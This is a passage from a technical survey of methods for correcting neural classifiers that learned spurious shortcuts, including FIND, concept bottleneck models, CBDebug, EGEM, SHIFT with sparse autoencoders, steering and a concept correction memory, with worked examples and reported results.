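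But a low rank doesn't force training to find that solution. Ten photographs will normally give the layer ten linearly independent inputs. Training can then set $A$ so that a rank-1 adapter changes the layer's output by a different amount for each input, which is enough to memorise ten corrections. Freezing the original weights does not guarantee the old behaviour, because the adapter changes the output for any input that $A$ does not map to zero. But since those weights are unchanged, a user can detach the adapter and get the old network back.

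Adapters also save less computation than their size suggests, because each training step still runs the example through the whole network and sends gradients back as far as the earliest adapter. They avoid calculating gradients for the frozen weights, which is roughly a third of the work, and they save a good deal of memory. The experiments on last-layer retraining provide little evidence about how well adapters would work with a few corrections, since those experiments leave the earlier layers unchanged.

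### Switching off features that people reject

A balanced set tells training which features to use only indirectly. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, let people inspect the features and switch off the bad ones. Their text classifiers were small networks with 30 features, each of which responds to certain phrases of two to four words. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each feature, the program traces high values back to the phrases in the training texts that caused them, and draws a word cloud in which stronger phrases are larger.
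2. People look at the word cloud and say which class it fits, if any.
3. If their answer differs from the class that the feature supports in the network, the program disables the feature.
4. The program freezes the part of the network that calculates the features and fine-tunes the last layer on the original training data.

The last layer calculates

$$\mathbf{p} = \operatorname{softmax}\bigl((W \odot Q)\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}\bigr),$$

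where $\mathbf{f}$ holds the 30 features, $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the layer's weights, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. $Q$ is a mask that starts with a 1 in every position. Disabling a feature sets its column in $Q$ to zero, and fine-tuning cannot switch it back on. For two classes the last layer has 62 parameters, compared with 27,030 in the layers that calculate the features and 120 million in a fixed table of word vectors. Fine-tuning on all the original data is therefore cheap, and it restrains the 62 parameters far better than a few corrections could.

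Ten crowd workers judged each word cloud. In a first experiment with restaurant reviews, the researchers used the workers' ratings to divide the features into three groups of ten. Disabling the highest-rated group lowered the average F1 score from 0.732 to 0.676, while disabling the lowest-rated group raised it to 0.743. The increase is well within the variation between training runs, but the fall suggests that people could recognise useful features from the word clouds. With a recurrent network, the ratings no longer matched the features' usefulness.

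The second experiment examined gender bias in two tasks, deciding whether a short biography described a surgeon or a nurse and detecting abusive posts. The bias scores in the table add up how far the error rates for texts about men and about women differ from the overall rate, so lower is better.

| Task | Who chose | Features disabled | Bias in false positives | Bias in false negatives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
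| Surgeon or nurse | nobody | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| | crowd workers | 11.3 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| | one strict annotator | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive or not | nobody | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| | crowd workers | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| | one strict annotator | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

In the first task, the workers' choices more than halved one kind of bias with little loss of accuracy. In the second, they made the bias worse. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women. The workers kept these features because they fit the class, and the fine-tuned model may have relied on them more with 12 others disabled. The strict annotator disabled every feature that involved gender, which reduced the bias but also discarded what those features had learned about abuse. A mask cannot separate gender from abuse within a feature, because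 the two are mixed in the frozen part of the model.

The third experiment used posts about atheism and Christianity from the same collection as the newsgroup classifier described earlier, which had learned to recognise authors' names. The workers disabled about 14 of the 30 features. The F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on posts from the collection but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same subjects, as one would expect if the workers had removed a shortcut. With clothing reviews, where the shortcuts were less obvious, they disabled six features, and the gains on other kinds of review were smaller.

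In FIND, disabling one feature affects every text, so each judgement has a large effect. Its main limitation is the number of judgements it needs. With ten workers per word cloud, a network with 30 features needs 300 judgements, and BERT, with 768 features, would need 7,680. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest disabling larger components in such networks. In the second and third experiments, they did not compare disabling the features workers chose with disabling the same number at random, so some of the benefit could come from having a smaller classifier.

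### Concept bottleneck models

People use word clouds to try to work out what a feature means after training. A *concept bottleneck model* avoids this guesswork by first predicting concepts that people have named, then calculating its answer from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) expresses this as $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns an input $x$ into concepts and $f$ turns the concepts into an answer. One model in the paper graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. Another identified 200 bird species using 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape.

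A user who sees a wrong concept can replace it, and the model's answer changes immediately without any training. In a simulation that used the dataset's true values as corrections, correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the typical error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Each correction applies only to that X-ray, so the model will make the same mistake on the next one.

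The bottleneck can offer some protection against spurious features even before anyone corrects the model. Koh and colleagues gave each bird species its own type of background in training and reshuffled the backgrounds for the test. A standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test pictures, and the best bottleneck models misclassified 48.2%. A concept such as "black wings" occurs in many species and so against many backgrounds, which makes the background a poor guide to it. On ordinary bird photographs, the best bottleneck model did slightly worse than the standard network, with an error rate of 19.9% compared with 17.5%. The larger drawback is that someone has to label the concepts in the training data.

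### Pruning concepts

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the bottleneck on top of a network that already exists. The network stays frozen. For each concept, they take 50 pairs of images, with one image in each pair that shows the concept and one that doesn't, and find the direction $c_i$ in the network's features that best separates them. The score for concept $i$ in a new image is

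$$\frac{f(x) \cdot c_i}{\|c_i\|^2},$$

where $f(x)$ now stands for the image's features. The images do not have to come from the original training set. For networks that link images and text, the name of the concept can supply the direction without any labelled images. A small linear model then learns to predict the class from the concept scores.

To correct this model, a user *prunes* a concept by setting its weight for a class to zero. Suppose the model recognises tables with weights of 0.6 on "dog", 0.3 on "legs" and 0.1 on "wood", because every table in the training photographs had a dog beside it. Pruning "dog" reduces the class's total weight to 0.4, so the model will tend to predict other classes instead. The researchers therefore also tried multiplying the remaining weights by $1 + 0.6/0.4 = 2.5$, which gives 0.75 and 0.25 and restores the total.

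They tested both versions on ten tasks where an object always appeared with a certain companion in training but never with it in the test. Average accuracy was 65.6% before the edit, 68.6% after pruning and 75.0% after pruning and rescaling, so most of the gain came from rescaling. Fine-tuning the linear model on examples from the test setting gave 85.9%.

In a second study, 30 volunteers with machine-learning experience chose which concepts to prune from the ten with the largest weights for a class, without knowing which one was spurious. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts in 34.3 seconds per task, less than half the 79 seconds that *What's the Point* reports for outlining one object.

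| Version | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| No edit | 62.0% |
| Random concepts removed | 60.4% |
| Users' choices removed | 71.9% |
| Best choices, using test data | 74.0% |
| Fine-tuned on test-setting data | 82.4% |

Each of the 30 users improved the model on average across the nine tasks, and eight improved it on every task. Their edits achieved about half the gain of fine-tuning on photographs from the new setting, which somebody would have to collect and label. The comparison with random removals shows that the users' judgement mattered. However, the scores cover only the class whose companion had changed, so they do not measure whether the edits made other classes worse.

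Pruning affects only the information that passes through the concepts. With 170 concepts and 100 object classes, the bottleneck lowered accuracy from 70.1% to 52.0%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues raised it to 68.0% by adding a second linear model that uses the frozen network's features directly. This second path can still carry information about dogs after a user has pruned the concept "dog". In the ten controlled tasks, pruning and rescaling improved accuracy by 9.3 points without the second path and 5.8 points with it. In the user study, the gains were nearly the same with and without it.

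### Retraining after a concept is gone

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (September 2025), Enouen and Galhotra gave two reasons why removing concepts may not be enough. The remaining concepts can carry the same information, as "sand" does when "beach" is gone. The model may also have relied so heavily on the removed concepts that it can no longer do the task well. Ordinary retraining on the old data does not solve this, because that data still contains the shortcut. In one of their bird classifiers, "forest" and "tree" were among the top concepts for land birds. After they removed both and retrained the model in the ordinary way, "bamboo" took the place of those concepts.

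Their method, CBDebug, uses the removed concepts to change the training data. The user only has to mark concepts as spurious. The program then scores every training image for those concepts and calculates a weight for each image in the following way. It makes a second copy of the dataset in which it shuffles the class labels, so that the marked concepts no longer go with any class. It trains a small classifier to estimate the probability $\eta$ that a given combination of label and concept scores comes from the shuffled copy. The weight is

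$$u = \frac{\eta}{1 - \eta}.$$

Suppose 45 of 100 photographs show wolves on snow, 45 show huskies on grass, five show wolves on grass, and five show huskies on snow. Shuffling the labels gives about 25 of each combination. For a wolf on snow, $\eta$ is 25 / (25 + 45), or 0.36, and the weight is 0.56. For a husky on snow, $\eta$ is 25 / (25 + 5), or 0.83, and the weight is 5. Each combination then has a total weight of 25. One judgement about snow and grass is enough to produce the kind of balance that last-layer retraining depends on, without anyone having to sort the photographs.

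But ten photographs now have half of the total weight, so the model may overfit to them. CBDebug therefore also alters images with low weights, by blending in a picture of a marked concept or pasting in patches that show it, and keeps their labels. In the example, it would alter the wolves on snow and the huskies on grass and leave the ten rare photographs unchanged. Finally, it retrains the model on the weighted and altered images.

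Enouen and Galhotra retrained only the last linear layer of post-hoc concept bottleneck models. They also tested PIP-Net, which uses typical image patches as concepts, and fine-tuned it in full. Six computer science students marked the concepts in the main experiment. The second dataset, MetaShift, contains images of cats and dogs, with indoor and outdoor scenes as the shortcut. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

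| Version | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Concepts removed | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Removed, then weighting only | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

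CBDebug improved on the original in all four columns, while removal alone made both post-hoc models worse. The harm from removal seems to conflict with the success of pruning in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' study. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that their post-hoc models, which used only about 10 to 30 concepts, had too few left after the removal. They also set the removed concepts' weights to zero without rescaling the rest, and that version of pruning had gained only three points in the earlier study.

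The third column has the largest gain but the least reliable numbers. CBDebug's standard deviation there is 16 points, and weighting alone did slightly better. The students also agreed less about which text concepts were spurious (on average 51% on Waterbirds and 45% on MetaShift) than about which of PIP-Net's image patches were (98% and 82%). Retraining the whole PIP-Net network took half as many epochs as its original training, so the method takes little compute only when the backbone stays frozen.

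In a further experiment with post-hoc models, the language model GPT-3.5-turbo replaced the students. For a classifier that distinguishes blond from dark hair, where gender is the shortcut, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. For skin lesions, the rate at which the model ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one rose from 39.3% to 58.0%, which is still close to the 50% expected from guessing.

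## Editing the model without gradient training

Pruning a concept or rebalancing the training data requires someone to notice the fault first. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) considers a user who cannot notice it. The user downloads an image classifier from a company that does not share its training data. Many of the horse pictures in that data had a copyright tag in the corner, so the classifier treats the tag as evidence of a horse. The user's own pictures have no tags. The classifier labels them correctly, the explanations highlight the animals, and the user approves them all. The fault appears only later, when the classifier labels a picture of a cat as a horse because it has a copyright tag.

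Fine-tuning on the approved pictures may not help, because it barely changes the weights on features those pictures lack, as in the earlier example of forgetting. A neuron that responds only to copyright tags, for instance, does not activate on any approved picture.

### Weakening what the approved examples do not use

Linhardt and colleagues' method, Explanation-Guided Exposure Minimization (EGEM), keeps what the network used on the approved examples and weakens the rest. Suppose a neuron with activation $a$ feeds the next layer through a weight $w$, so that it contributes $aw$. EGEM looks for a new weight that meets two aims. On the approved examples, the contribution should stay close to its old value, which keeps the approved explanations the same. The weight should also be small, so that the neuron has little influence on examples nobody has seen. Together these give

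$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(aw - aw_{\text{old}})^2\bigr] + \lambda w^2,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the approved examples and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the second aim. The minimum is where the derivative with respect to $w$ is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[a^2]\,(w - w_{\text{old}}) + \lambda w = 0.$$

Solving for $w$ shows that the old weight shrinks by a factor that depends only on the neuron's activation. The program can therefore leave the weights alone and multiply the activation by

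$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a^2] + \lambda}.$$

The full derivation also includes how strongly the output depends on the next layer, but that factor cancels if it is independent of $a$.

With $\lambda = 1$, a neuron whose mean squared activation is 4 keeps 4/5, or 80%, of its signal, while one whose mean squared activation is 0.01 keeps 0.01/1.01, or about 1%. The neuron for copyright tags never fires on the approved pictures, so it loses its signal completely. Fine-tuning on a small set can teach the network a new shortcut, but EGEM cannot, because $c$ is never above 1.

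Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult because clean pictures cannot show how much pruning would fix the hidden fault. A user who picked the value with the best accuracy on clean pictures might not prune at all. Linhardt and colleagues instead used the strongest pruning that lowered accuracy on clean validation pictures by no more than 5%. They suggest setting this limit between 1% and 5%.

### When one neuron serves two purposes

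EGEM works best when the spurious feature has its own neurons. For example, a horse might raise two neurons by the same amount, while a copyright tag raises the first and lowers the second. Both neurons then vary a lot in the approved pictures because of the horses. If each has an average of 0 and a mean square of 4, EGEM keeps 80% of both neurons' signal, and therefore 80% of the tag's signal.

A second version, PCA-EGEM, first applies principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of neurons that vary most across the approved pictures. In the example, the two neurons always have equal activations in these pictures, so the combination $(a_1 + a_2)/\sqrt{2}$ has a mean square of 8 and keeps 89% of its signal. The combination $(a_1 - a_2)/\sqrt{2}$ is always zero there and keeps none. The program scales the combinations by these amounts and converts them back into neuron activations.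 This removes the tag's effect while leaving most of the horse's.

Linhardt and colleagues compared EGEM and PCA-EGEM on handwritten digits with 50 approved examples per class. Both worked when the spurious feature was a few bright pixels in a corner. When it was a blur, a change of colour or a missing lower half, only EGEM lost accuracy.

### What the experiments found

The main experiments used digits, skin lesions and four pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The spurious features were corner pixels, coloured patches, watermarks with web addresses, and grey frames. For each class, the researchers used 700 correctly classified pictures without the spurious feature, repeating some if the class had too few, and assumed that a user would approve them all. They tested each network on clean pictures and on the same pictures with the spurious feature added to every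 class.

The comparison included fitting a new last layer on the approved pictures and fine-tuning the whole network on them. On the digits, the original network lost about 30% of its accuracy when every picture had the corner pixels, and all the methods largely fixed this. On the skin lesions, no method removed the problem completely, but only PCA-EGEM raised accuracy on pictures with patches by more than ten points, and it kept its accuracy on clean ones. Fine-tuning improved accuracy on clean pictures and left accuracy on pictures with patches almost unchanged. That fits the argument about silent neurons, but the step size of only $10^{-7}$ may have kept the network from changing much.

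PCA-EGEM was also the most robust method on two of the three pairs with watermarks, while fine-tuning did better on the third. No method helped with the grey frames, which had little effect on the original network.

Fine-tuning also needed more data. With the corner pixels present, it took more than 200 digits per class to reach 90% accuracy, while every other method reached it with 25. Small samples also hurt PCA-EGEM because they often left out useful features, which it then pruned.

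In one test, the researchers added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive film reviews in a training set. The classifier came to treat the sentence as praise, apparently because its vocabulary splits "unrefined" into pieces that include "fine". PCA-EGEM used 2,000 ordinary reviews to edit the classifier.

| Test reviews | Original classifier | After PCA-EGEM |
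|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| Sentence added to every review | 50.0% | 88.8% |

The edit gave up about two points on ordinary reviews and fixed nearly all of a fault that none of the 2,000 reviews contained.

These edits take little computation. The researchers tried 14 pruning strengths on up to 5,600 skin-lesion pictures, which required at most about 78,000 passes through the network and no gradients. That is under 1% of the 10.2 million training passes in the earlier refitting example. However, if a person spent five seconds on each of 5,600 explanations, approving them would take nearly eight hours.

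### The risk to rare but valid features

EGEM suppresses features that are rare or absent in the approved examples, whether they are good or bad. Suppose a neuron detects a rare sign of disease and has an activation of 4 in one of 1,000 approved photographs and 0 in the rest. Its mean squared activation is 16/1,000 = 0.016, so with $\lambda = 1$ it keeps only 1.6% of its signal. The network may then miss the next patient with that sign.

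Linhardt and colleagues found that PCA-EGEM improved a classifier of blond hair on some portraits and worsened it on others. They used 200 portraits per class in which the attribution fell mainly on the hair. The original network had treated shirt collars as evidence against blond hair. After PCA-EGEM it did so much less, and it found more of the blond people among men and people wearing neckties. But it found fewer among people wearing hats and in blurry portraits, where the hair is hard to see and the original network had probably relied on weaker clues such as make-up. When a user approves only clear portraits, the approved examples don't lead PCA-EGEM to keep those clues.

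### Choosing where to edit with one corrected picture

If a picture reveals the fault, an edit can target it directly. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, start with a picture that contains the spurious feature and a copy without it. They change a layer so that the original produces the activations that the copy already produces.

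If the layer multiplies its input features $k$ by a matrix $W$, the edited matrix is

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}.$$

Here $k^*$ holds the input features of the picture with the spurious feature. The matrix $C$ records how strongly features occur, alone and together, across the data, and $\Lambda$ is a vector that the program finds. For any other input $k$, the layer's output changes by $\Lambda$ times the number $k^{*\top}C^{-1}k$, so the edit has almost no effect when that number is close to zero.

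The edit has the same form as a rank-1 adapter but less freedom to memorise examples, because $k^*$ and $C$ determine in advance which inputs it responds to, whereas an adapter learns this during training. The program still uses gradients to find $\Lambda$, so the edit is a very restricted kind of training. For a layer with 512 outputs, each edit has 512 adjustable numbers.

Earlier methods usually edited the last feature layer. Yang and colleagues found that the best layer to edit varied between networks, so they use attributions to choose it. Their method gradually changes a picture with the spurious feature into a clean copy and measures how much each layer's features contribute to the change in the prediction. It then picks the layer where those contributions best match the direction that an edit can alter. After editing that layer, it measures again and may choose a different one. It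 stops when the predictions for the two pictures are close enough or when overall accuracy has fallen beyond a set limit. When the researchers edited each candidate layer separately, the method's first choice proved best for 80% of the ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 networks and 50% of the EfficientNet-B4 networks. These percentages come from only 12 networks.

For the main test of spurious features, the researchers added a logo to about half of the training pictures in one class. A network that does not rely on the logo should be equally accurate on pictures of that class with and without it. Fine-tuning changed only the last convolutional layer.

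| Data | Version | All test pictures | Affected class, no logo | Affected class, with logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 94.0% | 94.4% | 100.0% |
| | Fine-tuned on 20 clean copies | 93.5% | 89.0% | 99.6% |
| | Edited with 1 clean copy | 92.9% | 94.3% | 96.2% |
| | Edited with 20 clean copies | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.4% |
| ImageNet | Original | 69.0% | 81.3% | 91.7% |
| | Fine-tuned on 20 clean copies | 68.2% | 64.6% | 75.0% |
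| | Edited with 1 clean copy | 67.5% | 81.7% | 85.8% |
| | Edited with 20 clean copies | 68.9% | 81.3% | 83.3% |

Editing the model with one corrected picture removed most of the logo's effect but lowered overall accuracy by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on ImageNet. With 20 corrected pictures, the drop was close to zero. The ImageNet class has only about 50 test pictures, so a single picture changes its accuracy by about two points.

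The edit also worked on real photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches occurred only beside benign lesions. It used ten photographs that someone had corrected by hand, covering each patch with skin from elsewhere in the photograph. The difference between lesions with and without patches fell from 26 points to 1.5, and overall accuracy rose from 79% to 80%.

The improvement was smaller on Waterbirds, where the spurious feature is the whole background. Ten corrected samples raised worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to 69.2%, with almost no change in overall accuracy. The improved worst-group accuracy is still below the 73.8% that Kirichenko and colleagues' network reached on the standard version of the dataset before any correction. Forests and lakes vary more between pictures than a logo does, so an edit built from a few examples may not cover them all.

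The method needs the corrected pairs and enough other data to calculate $C$ and check for side effects. It therefore suits a user who has the training data but wants to avoid a refit, rather than one who has only a downloaded network.

### SHIFT and sparse autoencoders

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces SHIFT, a method that lets people correct a text classifier by judging its features, as FIND does with word clouds. Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, and when Marks and colleagues tried to judge neurons, they could interpret almost none and gave up. SHIFT first splits the activations into features that are easier to interpret.

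It does this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the language model's activations from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. It writes an activation $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is its strength, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Training minimises the size of $\varepsilon$ plus a penalty on the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. It needs no labels. In a biography of a nurse, for instance, the activation might be 3 times a direction for hospitals plus 2 times a direction for female pronouns. Setting the second strength to zero removes the pronouns and leaves the hospitals.

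SHIFT has four steps:

1. The program uses gradients to estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's answers, and keeps the ones that matter most.
2. A person looks at the texts in which each of those features is strongest and at the words it makes more likely, then decides whether the feature is relevant to the task.
3. The program sets the irrelevant features to zero for every input.
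4. If accuracy has suffered, the program can train the edited classifier further on the original data.

In the experiment, a classifier based on the small language model Pythia-70M had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could not learn from the labels whether to use profession or gender. Step 1 left 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so the ideal is 50%.

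| Version | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Classifier using named concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
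| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing the features raised worst-group accuracy by over 50 points without new labels. Further training added another 13 points, bringing it close to that of a classifier trained on balanced data. Retraining on biased data could have brought the shortcut back, as it did in Enouen and Galhotra's bird classifier, where "bamboo" replaced "forest". Here the edit seems to have removed enough of the gender information to prevent that.

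The fourth and fifth rows show that human judgement was as good a guide as balanced labels for overall accuracy, and a better one for the worst group. However, the judges were the researchers who had built the shortcut into the data, so the experiment does not show how well other people would do with an unfamiliar fault. It also covered only one task and one small model.

### Steering from 50 examples

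A person can also change a language model's behaviour without judging individual features. In *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025) do this with written comments or guidelines, such as a legal definition of hate speech. This feedback describes how to judge a text rather than correcting an explanation, but it is similarly scarce.

For each of 50 texts, the program runs the language model once with the feedback in the prompt and once without it. A sparse autoencoder turns the activations from both runs into feature strengths. The program averages the differences between the two runs over the 50 texts and adds this average to the feature strengths for every later input. The language model's weights stay the same, so a user can undo the change by omitting the addition.

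Luo and colleagues tested this on opinion surveys from different countries, hate speech and legally harmful misinformation. The last column of the table shows the results when the model had all the available feedback for each text and the program combined the answers the model gave under different people's feedback. The survey scores measure distance from people's real answers, so lower is better. The others are F1 scores out of 100.

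| Task | Model | No feedback | Three examples in the prompt | Steering from 50 texts | Full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion surveys (distance) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.345 | 0.347 | 0.291 | 0.245 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 0.414 | 0.290 | 0.289 | 0.239 |
| Hate speech (F1) | Llama 3.1 8B | 15.3 | 33.0 | 30.4 | 23.7 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 36.8 | 46.3 | 21.4 | 77.7 |
| Misinformation (F1) | Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 18.7 |
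| | Gemma 2 9B | 12.6 | 5.1 | 17.8 | 18.9 |

Steering was better than no feedback in five of the six cases, and full feedback was better than steering in five. Luo and colleagues conclude that full feedback is still preferable where available. Using up to 150 texts instead of 50 made no difference. On hate speech, putting three examples in the prompt worked better than steering for both models.

Most F1 scores were still low after steering, and the researchers saw no sign that the model understood the tasks any better. Steering adds the same vector for every input, whether or not the feedback applies to it. It also produced more nonsensical text than combining answers alone, and the best layer to steer varied with the task and the model.

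### What the autoencoder costs

Once an autoencoder exists, SHIFT and steering take little compute. Building a steering vector from 50 texts takes 100 runs of the model. Training the autoencoder takes much more compute, and Marks and colleagues describe it as a large computation that has to be done once.

Together, their autoencoders have more than eight times as many weights as the model. Pythia-70M represents each word or piece of a word with 512 numbers at each layer. Each autoencoder has 64 times as many features, or 32,768, and about 34 million weights. With three autoencoders for each of the model's six layers, the total is about 600 million weights, compared with 70 million in the model. The autoencoders provide roughly 590,000 features, of which the researchers had to inspect 67.

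Training an autoencoder is worthwhile if many people will correct the same model. Luo and colleagues used published autoencoders that others had trained for Llama and Gemma. They say that for a model without one, training an autoencoder arguably takes more compute than fine-tuning a small part of the model. They note that steering the activations directly might also work, but they did not test this, so their results do not show that the autoencoder was necessary.

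### Whether the features are reliable

*SAEBench* (2025) turns SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders, with a program choosing the features to remove. The score is

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}},$$

where the three accuracies are for the edited classifier, the biased one and one trained without the bias. Marks and colleagues' profession accuracies would give (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a change to how autoencoders learn raised this score consistently for a larger Pythia model, so the features may be getting better for this purpose.

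Other recent evidence is less encouraging. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data built from known features. Three of them found only 7–9% of those features, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. The paper also compared fully trained autoencoders, on activations from real models, with versions in which the feature directions or the pattern of activity were partly random. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72.

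The SHIFT result still holds despite this, because the balanced test measured the classifier's behaviour directly. But a convincing description of a feature becomes weaker evidence that removing the feature will work. Marks and colleagues compared their features with neurons but not with a partly random autoencoder, which would have been a useful control. A user without balanced test data would find it hard to tell whether an edit had worked.

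The features can also fail to match what a person wants to correct. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compared autoencoders with features built from labels in the language model GPT-2 Small. The autoencoders' features were interpretable but gave less control over the model. Sometimes one concept hid another that was only slightly weaker, so if gender were the hidden concept, nobody would see a gender feature to remove. Other times, a simple two-way distinction split into many small features, all of which a person would have to find and mark.

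A different autoencoder may split the same activations into different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. If someone trains a new autoencoder for the same model, people may therefore have to judge its features from scratch.

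## Storing corrections outside the model's weights

A correction to a model's weights or features only makes sense for that model. A program can instead save each correction with the case that prompted it and reapply it when a similar case comes up. This doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't erase anything the model has already learned.

When corrections are stored outside the weights, overfitting depends on how similar a new case must be to the corrected one for the correction to apply. Someone has to choose a limit between requiring an identical photograph, which would fix nothing else, and accepting every photograph, which would spoil predictions that were right.

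### Reusing corrected concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, replacing a wrong concept fixes the answer for one input only. Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, add a memory so that the replacement can serve again. Their concept bottleneck memory model, CB2M, works as follows:

1. When a person corrects a picture's concepts, the program saves the corrected concepts and the picture's encoding, which is the list of numbers that enters the last layer of the concept-predicting network.
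2. For each new picture, the program calculates the encoding and finds the nearest one in the memory.
3. If the distance between the two is at most a threshold $t$, the program overwrites the new picture's concepts with the saved ones. Otherwise it leaves them alone.
4. The rest of the model calculates the answer from the resulting concepts.

The distance is the straight-line distance between encodings. Suppose each encoding had only two numbers, and the memory held one mistake, a crow at (2, 1) whose wings the model had wrongly labeled brown. A new picture at (3, 3) is √5, or about 2.2, from the crow, and another at (6, 4) is 5 from it. With a threshold of 3.5, which Steinmann and colleagues used for birds, the first picture gets the crow's corrected concepts and the second keeps the concepts the model predicted for it.

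The saved concepts are right for the crow but may be wrong for its neighbour. In the bird dataset, every picture of a species has the same concept values, so a full correction practically identifies the species. If the picture at (3, 3) shows a blackbird, using the saved correction will probably cause it to be classified as a crow. The correction also doesn't include a rule such as "ignore the background", and the network still predicts concepts exactly as before.

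### Choosing the threshold

A wide threshold lets each correction reach more pictures, including more that need a different correction or none. A narrow one rarely does harm but rarely helps either. Steinmann and colleagues look for the largest $t$ that satisfies

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{memory}}(t) \ge \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{base}},$$

where the two sides are the model's accuracy with and without the memory. They fill the memory with the model's mistakes on validation pictures, take the right concepts from the labels, and try a range of thresholds on the training pictures. Trying a threshold involves no training, so the search takes little computation. The values they chose for handwritten digits ranged from 4 to 8.5, so a good threshold for one network may be a bad one for another.

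On its own, this condition would allow a threshold that corrects 30 answers and makes 30 others wrong. Applying it also requires many labelled mistakes. Someone with ten corrections would have almost no evidence for choosing $t$, just as they would have almost none for choosing the step size in fine-tuning.

In practice, the thresholds turned out to be cautious:

| Test data | Mistakes that got no stored correction | Right answers that got one anyway |
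|---|---|---|
| Altered bird pictures | 87% | 0.8% |
| Digits, with few 9s in training | 64% | 1.1% |
| Digits, with misleading colours in training | 73% | 3.2% |

Steinmann and colleagues accept the high figures in the first column because they want the corrections the program reuses to be reliable. They also found that a fuller memory made reused corrections less accurate. Each new entry covers a little more of the space of possible picture encodings, so a threshold that was safe with 50 corrections may be too wide with 5,000.

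### How the memory compares with fine-tuning

Simulated users supplied all the corrections. In the bird experiment, they gave corrections for the original test pictures, and the researchers then tested the model on copies of those pictures altered with blur, noise, changed colours or blacked-out areas. The result shows that the program can match an altered photograph to its original, but it provides little evidence of how well the program handles new photographs.

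The digit models classified numbers as odd or even, with the digit itself as the concept. In one version, the researchers removed 95% of the 9s from the training data. In the other, a digit's colour was a spurious feature, and the corrections came from 1,000 digits without that spurious correlation. The table gives class accuracy, the share of final answers that were right.

| Test data | No corrections | Memory | Fine-tuned for 1 epoch | Fine-tuned for 5–10 epochs |
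|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered bird pictures | 64.8% | 69.1% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Digits, few 9s | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Digits, misleading colours | 68.6% | 74.9% | 70.6% | 88.1% |

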